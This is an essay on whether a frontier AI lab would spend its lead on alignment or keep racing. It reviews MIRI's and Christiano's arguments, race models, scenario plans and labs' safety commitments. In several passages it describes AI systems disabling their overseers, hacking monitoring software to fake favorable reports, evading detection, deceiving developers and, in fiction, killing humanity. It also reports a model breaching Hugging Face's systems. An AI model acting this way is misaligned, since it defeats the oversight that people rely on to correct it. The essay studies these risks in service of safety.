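# Would a leading AGI lab spend its lead on alignment instead of racing on?

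## What spending a lead means, and the argument between MIRI and Paul Christiano

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. They are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Many researchers inside and outside these labs fear that a system more capable than its developers could escape their control. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody has a reliable way to do this yet.

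One old hope is that a careful lab will reach AGI first and use its head start to do alignment work properly. The lab could also use the head start to get further ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have long doubted that a head start would save anyone. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, has been more hopeful about careful labs, as have the researchers Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky.

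### A lead in months

A lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A lab spends, or burns, its lead when it delays capability gains to do safety work, which lets rivals catch up by the length of the delay.

Suppose a lab is nine months ahead and stops making its systems more capable until it has aligned its current one. If the alignment work takes six months, the lab finishes three months ahead. If it takes twenty-four months, the nearest rival catches up after nine, when the lab still has fifteen months of work left. The lab must then continue the work while falling behind, abandon it, or persuade the rival to stop as well.

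A lab with a lead of L months whose alignment work adds A months has L − A months left to use the aligned system. If A is larger than L, someone else catches up before the aligned system is ready. Theft of the lab's code can cut L to almost nothing, and doing much of the safety work early makes A smaller.

Whether a lab has a lead, whether it would spend it, and whether spending it would be enough are separate questions that are easy to confuse. For example, a lab may keep racing despite a nine-month lead, or have leaders who would gladly stop but be only two weeks ahead. MIRI's writing on leads mostly covers whether the time would be enough, and much less whether labs would be willing to spend it.

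### MIRI's case

The argument assumes that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and that aligning an AGI will add a good deal of time to building it. Other groups will reach AGI soon after the leader, and some of them will be less careful. If a careful leader merely holds back its own system, the next group can still cause the disaster. The leader therefore has to align its system in time and then use it to take a single action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky calls such an action a pivotal act.

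The argument depends mostly on the premise about time. Soares tried to make that premise concrete in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017 but published only years later. He imagined a company, DeepAI, that more or less understands how to build AGI. If it were reckless, it could have its system in recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) within a year. Soares then listed seventeen kinds of problems the team might discover that would force it to stop and rebuild large parts of the system.

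For example, the team may want alarms that go off when the system thinks along forbidden lines, but find that nobody can read its thoughts well enough to build them, or that the code needs heavy rewriting before a monitor can run without slowing everything intolerably. Or the developers may learn that the system's goals differ from their own. They have only steered it with rewards derived from huge amounts of data, no such data exist for the task they now care about, and they have no other way to point the system at a goal. Or the system may turn out to be easy to trick or blackmail, when the team had planned to send it out among hostile people. Soares thought that hardening it would take many months, as would separating its tangled parts so that engineers could change one without breaking another. Two such repairs in a row could use up a nine-month lead.

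He also warned about shortcuts. Fixing the cause of a problem takes longer than removing its symptoms, and a team with good detectors can keep removing symptoms until the detectors find nothing, without making the system any safer.

The list has obvious limits as evidence. Soares gave no probabilities or total, and he later called it narrow, the first things that came to one person's mind on a particular day. By then he was also more pessimistic, and expected the trouble to come earlier, with developers who catch glimpses of a system thinking about killing people and have no idea how to change it. He deliberately left out the "easy temptations" that a team would have to resist. The list is therefore evidence about how long alignment might take, but not about whether a team would agree to take that long.

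According to a preface to Soares's list, humanity needs a highly safety-conscious group with enough of an advantage to hope for a lead of more than a year, and enough secrecy to keep it. Yudkowsky set out a fuller list of requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017) and graded each from "token" upwards.

| Requirement | What Yudkowsky counted as adequate |
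|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone up to the governing board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff share information only with those who need it |
| Operational security | No major government could quietly steal the work without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff commit themselves to humanity's long-run good, and before that to not destroying humanity |
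| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent new alignment measures and has almost unlimited authority to apply them |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else |

Command, commitment and mindset concern whether a lab would spend its lead, while closure and security determine whether it still has one. On resources, Yudkowsky asked in his summary for a lead of at least one year over less cautious projects, though his grading scale counted only two years as adequate. He expected that for at least a year the developers would be unable to align their AGI well enough for a pivotal act, but anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought even a leak of the main ideas would be ruinous, because a careless imitator could then build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour.

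Yudkowsky thought that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join at the time. DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources, and he guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind also closed off a part of itself, secured it, put trustworthy people in charge and somehow acquired the right mindset. He thought OpenAI did better safety research but lagged behind DeepMind in several other respects. MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which a colleague reproduced in a comment under Yudkowsky's document, also concluded that no existing project met all the conditions. The summary includes an estimate that matters more for a leading lab, which is that MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". On that view, the lab with a nine-month lead faces the twenty-four-month job, or something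 worse.

### Would the leader hold back?

In a written discussion with mostly anonymous questioners in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected DeepMind to reach AGI first. If nobody stole the code and ran it at once, another group would get there a year later. If that group was Anthropic, he could "maybe" see it also declining to turn its system up to dangerous power. Within two more years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies. He could not see how the world would survive after that, since he thought the fourth group would not hold back even if the first three did.

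He thought that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he did not think their restraint would give them enough time. He expected another group to build AGI between three months and two years later, and he thought aligning a system powerful enough to stop that group would take longer. When a participant asked whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social difficulties, he said technical.

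Yudkowsky also raised doubts about willingness in the same conversation. He said many people in the field would be keen to build an unaligned AGI because they would find it exciting or profitable and did not expect it to end the world. He also worried that builders who feared an arms race might push too fast, too early. This second worry is the better reason to doubt that a leader would wait, because fear of an arms race could affect a careful lab as easily as a careless one.

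In 2022, Soares focused more on the organisation itself when he explained why he put the chance of ruin from AGI in our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that many things have to go right together. Either one organisation must lead alone for several years, or every organisation capable of building AGI must be cautious and avoid putting much pressure on the others. The team that gets there first has to care about alignment in the right way. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense social and time pressure, and staff who notice warning signs may need high standing to get anyone to act.

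Soares accepted that these conditions are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the rest, so nobody should simply multiply their probabilities. He treated a leading lab's willingness to slow down as another thing that might fail, without predicting that it would. He thought its judgement might also fail, because a lab could spend its whole lead in good faith on a method that does not work.

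### Christiano's replies

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of this. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that an international decision not to build it would be very hard to reach. He disagreed with MIRI about the period before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that AI would start improving itself extremely fast before it was much use for anything else, including alignment research. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would begin to propose ideas, spot flaws in them and suggest fixes well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he thought, they should also greatly speed up alignment research.

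For the lab nine months ahead, this could change the outcome. If AI triples the speed of alignment research, twenty-four months of work takes eight, and the lab finishes with a month to spare. If AI only doubles the speed, the work takes twelve months, three more than the lab has. But rivals have AI researchers too, and if their progress also triples, they close the nine-month gap in three months, leaving the leader no better off than before. Christiano's point helps the leader only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the rivals, perhaps because the leader has the better AI. Christiano himself wrote that AI would speed up both kinds of work, and that this does not make the problem go away.

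Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether people could trust an AI's work. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a superintelligence that was not yet aligned could fool people with its explanations, and that AI weak enough for people to check would be too weak to save the world. Christiano replied to arguments of this kind that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. He also had earlier, weaker systems in mind, and his argument did not require them to save the world in one go.

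Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. An aligned AI could lower the risk by advancing alignment research and by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are. It could also use up the "free energy", the spare resources and openings that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. No single contribution has to be decisive. If that is right, a lab with a short lead can do some good with it even if it cannot finish the job before its rivals catch up.

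His political objection seems to me harder to answer.

A lab strong enough to keep powerful computers out of everyone else's hands could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how forcefully they would respond. Persuading governments by ordinary means to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival overall.

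Christiano's main concession was that labs can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but in this case, he wrote, "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". He thought this lack of pressure made the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder, because researchers can still learn a lot from experiments in the meantime. A lab that spends its lead would be acting on arguments and early experiments while its products are selling well.

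In December 2022, Christiano estimated how long labs would wait on evidence of that sort, in an exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. He expected alignment to get between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looked. If the signs of danger were significant but subtle, he expected concern to cause three to six months of delay. In the middle of his range of bad scenarios, he expected one to two years, and he thought a longer delay would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

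These figures depend on the evidence being frightening enough. Christiano was thinking of tests in which an AI coup seemed to have a real chance of success, or experiments in which a system behaved well until it was clever enough to disable its overseer, then did so on its first attempt. He thought the leading labs would find such results compelling. Alfour disagreed. He expected alignment to get 1% to 5% of investment, much of it for work of little use, and he thought a capable system would not misbehave in the real world until it expected to win. Christiano conceded that a demonstration might lead to only a short delay if the fault proved hard to fix.

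Christiano expected a delay of three months to two years, the same range Yudkowsky gave for how long a careful leader would have before somebody else built AGI. The two ranges measure different things. If all the leading labs observe a delay, none of them loses its lead, whereas Yudkowsky was estimating the time until a group arrived that would not observe it. Still, much of their disagreement is about what researchers could achieve in a year or two.

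In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano headed, was promoting responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a lab states in advance which dangerous capabilities would require it to strengthen its safeguards or pause. The center presented this as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. A lab that commits in advance should find it easier to stop when it has a lot to lose by stopping, provided it keeps its word. Critics who wanted an immediate halt complained that the policies made continued scaling look safe.

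### An international halt, and a warning

MIRI gave up on relying on a careful leading lab. A colleague explained in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2017 document that, by the time MIRI published it, Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless people. If such a halt held, no lab would need to spend a lead, because no rival would be catching up.

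Christiano has grown more alarmed, but he still thinks labs can do a lot to reduce the risk. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He thought labs had a lot of power to lower the risk on their own, including by slowing down, but that getting it to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

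He also wrote that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. At that speed, a nine-month lead could separate a lab with useful AI researchers from a lab with a superintelligence, so the leader would have far more to lose by giving up its lead.

Two months later Christiano sounded more pessimistic. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he put at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *Driverless* and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) both report that he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few days later, he put the risk for the coming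 year nearer 10% than 1%. These are one person's judgements, and he had said in September that his numbers did not come from a precise model.

In the interview, Christiano also came close to what Yudkowsky had written about secrecy in 2017. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises the argument that China could steal a superintelligence while it was developing rapidly, and that the labs could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano therefore wanted labs to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at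 the two companies agreed on it, but admitted that his view is not widely held.

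## Models and scenarios of what a leading developer would do

Whether a lab waits depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Some researchers have modeled this choice as a simple game and worked out what rational players would do. Others have imagined a particular company in the last months before AGI and asked how it would use that time.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30%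 chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower holds back as long as

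s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. It cannot go as high as 0.8 and keep its lead, because the follower would then overtake it at a safety level of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it gets by holding back.

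The leader in this game always spends its lead on safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real lab can use a wide margin to win customers and investors, so the game leaves out much of the temptation to race on. It does show how much safety a willing leader can add and still win, and that this depends on the follower's attitude as well as on the gap between them.

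Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
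| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make a disaster more likely in all of these cases except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Having more competitors is also worse in a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), because splitting the industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

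In the model, the race is safest when teams do not know how close it is, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would let them win.

### When rivals can see each other and respond

The teams in that game choose once and cannot react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and this changes the result about information.

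In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number called the effective hazard, compares with two cutoffs:

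- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a shared slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader does best to wait for it. If the rival will race whatever happens, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 and racing earns it 0.3448. Racing earns only about 1.5% more, but that is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race. Both firms would be better off if they slowed down together, but the leader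 cannot bring that about by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that a leader may race forever if safety research is too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much. This is a problem for anyone who shares MIRI's view that alignment needs many years, because a profit-seeking leader has less reason to start waiting the longer the work would take.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, and firms doing safety research advance at half the speed of firms that race. A firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, a shared slowdown therefore holds only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who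 have employee-like access to a lab. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are more tempted to cut corners when they know their rivals' capabilities, but when firms can respond to one another, the same knowledge helps them trust a slowdown.

The model is a limited guide to whether a lab would spend its lead on alignment, because it assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A firm that pauses can only wait for that research, not move its own researchers onto alignment. The model also assumes that firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for the rest of society would make slowing down easier to sustain.

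*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This matches the role of the follower in the 2013 game. However, people's behaviour in a stylised race is a poor guide to how a company's board would act, and nobody has measured enmity or the effective hazard for the real frontier labs. The models show which conditions would make restraint stable, but they cannot predict whether OpenAI or Anthropic would slow down.

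### Shulman and Karnofsky on using the time

Carl Shulman, who helped devise the 2013 game, described a less tidy version of the problem in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagined private companies within months of one another. Each can take a risk now and perhaps make AGI first, or hold back and leave AGI to a competitor that will take much the same risk. A company that holds back therefore gives up a lot and makes the world only a little safer. Shulman concluded that governments must limit the race, for example by requiring safety inspections before companies train much larger systems. He was not confident that they would do it well, since officials who care mainly about outpacing foreign rivals may prefer the scientists who tell them not to worry.

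He thought a country with a longer lead had more choice. If it is a year or two ahead when AI starts to transform industry, it can refuse to build robot armies that might later overthrow it. It builds them once others draw close and it fears being helpless against them.

Shulman also explained why a developer might wait too long to use its lead. A capable AI could hack the computers that run the software for training and monitoring AI systems. The developer may then keep receiving favorable reports long after it has lost control, so a lab that waits for a visible emergency before using its lead may never see one.

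In 2022, Holden Karnofsky examined in detail what Magma, an imaginary cautious AI company, should ideally do, assuming it had good intentions. Magma expects that within a year it will be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar.

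Magma first spends its time on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. It also tries to reduce the pressure to race by merging with other labs or letting them own shares in it so that they profit from its success. It publishes evidence about the dangers, along with methods that even careless developers could use. An international body monitors other projects and presses them to take similar care.

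Once Magma trusts some of its systems, it deploys them to fix security holes, look for dangerous AI and help with further alignment work. It also keeps improving them so that safe systems stay ahead of unsafe ones. Karnofsky's Magma so spends part of its lead and then tries to keep the rest. Karnofsky hoped many such measures together would protect the world without the single decisive act that Yudkowsky thought necessary, though he accepted that governments might have to suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary.

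Karnofsky could imagine Magma ending its wait and taking a real risk with its own systems if others were about to deploy ones more likely to cause a catastrophe. He called this a last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because any developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first. A lab that was racing would also justify going ahead by saying that its rivals' systems were more dangerous.

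*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives two forecasters' odds that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI: 25% and 56%. They expected that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change the relative level of risk by only about 3% and 0.4% respectively. If they are right, the difficulty of the problem matters much more than Magma's willingness to work harder.

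Karnofsky also wrote a story in which the argument for caution loses. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a worried employee warns that a much larger model could lead to AI defeating humanity. A colleague replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor reaching the market first, and presents a chart showing that dangerous incidents have almost disappeared. The employee points out that the systems may just have become better at not getting caught. Karnofsky thought the story's details were very unlikely to match the future, but he called it his basic default picture of what would happen if people paid little attention to these dangers. He later went to work at Anthropic, one of the companies facing this choice.

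### When to pause, and whether anyone would

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a co-author. The plan recommends that a cautious lab spend its lead late, and it covers companies that differ in their willingness to stop. In Plan C, a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead, and its leaders would accept a delay of several months to lower the risk of an AI takeover, although they lean towards going on. In Plan D, the company keeps training more capable systems and its safety team can do nothing about it.

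Under Plan C, the company keeps developing its AIs until they can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, then pauses. The argument for waiting is that more capable AIs do more safety work in each month of the pause. The company uses most of its lead to make those AIs trustworthy, then has them build their successors. It saves the rest of the lead so that the AIs have time to work carefully too. For example, a lab nine months ahead might pause for seven months and leave the other two for its AIs.

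Under the plan, the company might pause earlier if it could no longer control its systems or if its lead were unusually large. Poor security could also justify an early slowdown, even though theft can erase a lead. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, they slow down when the American company does, so the delay barely reduces its lead.

Greenblatt and his co-author described a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan. They also expected real companies to behave much less reasonably and to scale past the point where they should pause.

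They also considered a more drastic choice, which they called self-immolation, in which the company stops improving its AI, lets its rivals overtake it, puts everything into safety and gives the results to whoever goes on. They thought this might look obviously right in hindsight, but that chief executives would strongly resist it. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described the same resistance in an interview with Tom Reed. He thought that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow AI down, but that the heads of the labs "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

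### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story with two endings. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. By mid-2026, it is about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese project. OpenBrain already uses its own AIs to speed up its research, but its security is too weak to keep out a determined government. If China stole its best model, Chinese research could go nearly 50% faster.

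The story divides in late 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is deceiving them. A committee of government officials and company executives has to decide whether to continue, so the choice is no longer the company's alone. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, according to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario. The system then aligns its successor to itself instead of to its developers, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon.

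In the other ending, the committee slows down. The United States combines its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power, and outside researchers join the alignment work. They switch to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor, so they can catch misalignment as it appears. These more transparent systems help them build a superintelligence that obeys senior OpenBrain and government officials. Humanity survives, but this small group of officials now has power over its future.

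OpenBrain can delay this long because it has a lead and also absorbs the resources of its American competitors, which a company acting by itself could not do. The happy ending also depends on the researchers finding a workable alignment method in the time available, and MIRI doubts that they would.

*AI 2027* says it aimed for predictive accuracy and recommends neither of its endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same start. That order suggests that they found racing the more natural continuation. Their 2026 follow-up does not try to predict what will happen. *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list, in which the United States shows more foresight and determination than they expected of it in the earlier scenario.

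### A wide lead over China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a wide lead over China, partly for safety. A lead of a year or two would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on alignment, which a lead of only a month or two would not allow. Shulman made a similar point about breathing room, but Aschenbrenner used it as a reason to move faster beforehand.

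The argument works only if racing to build a lead does not use up the time the lead is meant to provide. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) replied that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. They also rejected the view, common among supporters of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They argued that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer as well, that its supporters may overestimate what a winner gains, and that countries could rely on cooperation and deterrence instead.

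A leader is also less certain to win than the 2013 game suggests, because in that game the most capable team always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formula in which a leading country can lose even if both sides pause. If its advantage is as large as the uncertainty about the technology, it wins about 73% of the time. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It concludes that fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' calculations, and that a government that considers coming second infinitely bad will rationally remove safeguards to go faster.

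Officials' beliefs about defeat therefore matter as much as the size of the lead, and a campaign for a wide lead could strengthen their belief that defeat is unacceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who believe this might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. According to the paper, a race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy lengthens the time in which a rival can race unnoticed, which makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The United States might then have the lead Aschenbrenner wanted when AI becomes dangerous, but still be afraid to spend it on alignment.

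## What the labs promised before September 2026, and how the promises held

Since at least 2018, frontier labs have made written promises about how they would behave in a race. Some promised to stop under certain conditions, and others promised time or computing power for safety work. Several have since had to choose between honoring a promise and keeping up with a rival.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

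In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI expected the promise to apply typically once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

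The clause applies when OpenAI is behind, and it would help a careful leader by removing a rival. If OpenAI is nine months behind the leader and the next rival is fifteen months behind, the leader gains six months for alignment work when OpenAI drops out. However, OpenAI alone judges whether the other project is ahead, close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and competitors rarely judge one another so favorably.

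In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the clause and a cap on shareholder returns as reasons to trust its incentives. It gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement as part of the restructuring.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company's newer principles contain nothing like the clause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in those principles (*Our principles*, 2026) that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work".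 That could mean a shared pause, but the passage names no trigger and does not oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone. In October 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

### Months for GPT-4, and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had spent the time in between on safety research and testing, partly because it feared that a race would lower standards. It also disclosed that forecasters it had recruited thought delaying the release another six months would reduce the pressure on the rest of the industry to speed up, but it went ahead without that delay.

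GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market when OpenAI released it. By delaying the release, OpenAI lost some months of revenue but kept its lead, so this is a fair example of a leader using a comfortable margin for safety. It also suggests that a leader may be willing to use only a little of that margin, since OpenAI had been advised that waiting longer would help.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, to use over four years. Its job was to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Giving a team that much computing power is another way to spend a lead, because the company can't use the same chips to train more capable models or serve customers.

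Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. The promise had no yearly schedule, so there was no date on which the team could say OpenAI had broken it.

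OpenAI later accepted a safety burden of similar size. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI then introduced adds a computing overhead of about 20%. This fits Christiano's expectation that labs would solve the problems that visible failures force on them. But monitoring helps a lab catch a misbehaving system, while the Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to build one that would not misbehave.

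### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4, and set off a race to release products. Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out their own chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) also says the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI brought on the generative AI boom sooner.

Testing time shrank as rivals caught up. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before they finished. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with new models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were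 found only after two months. A few days after the report, OpenAI updated its safety framework to rely more on automated tests, and The Decoder noted the shorter testing times when it covered the change.

Automation may let a lab do the same testing in less time. The newspapers relied largely on anonymous insiders, but the dates in Google's case are public. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later, and the first version had little detail. Google explained that the early release was experimental. None of the three cases shows that a model was unsafe, but in all of them the lab kept to its launch schedule and fit the safety work around it.

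### Models that labs held back

Labs have also withheld models. In 2019, OpenAI waited nine months before releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that fear "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems step by step. A false alarm like this can make a lab less willing to wait next time.

Anthropic made a costlier choice in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then ChatGPT had become the world's best-known chatbot, with about 100 million users by one widely cited estimate. Nobody knows how many of those users Anthropic would have won by releasing Claude first. Anthropic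 gave up a commercial opening, but probably not much of a technical lead, because OpenAI finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August 2022.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave up general sales of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and promised up to $100 million in free usage. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI added stronger safeguards before releasing it.

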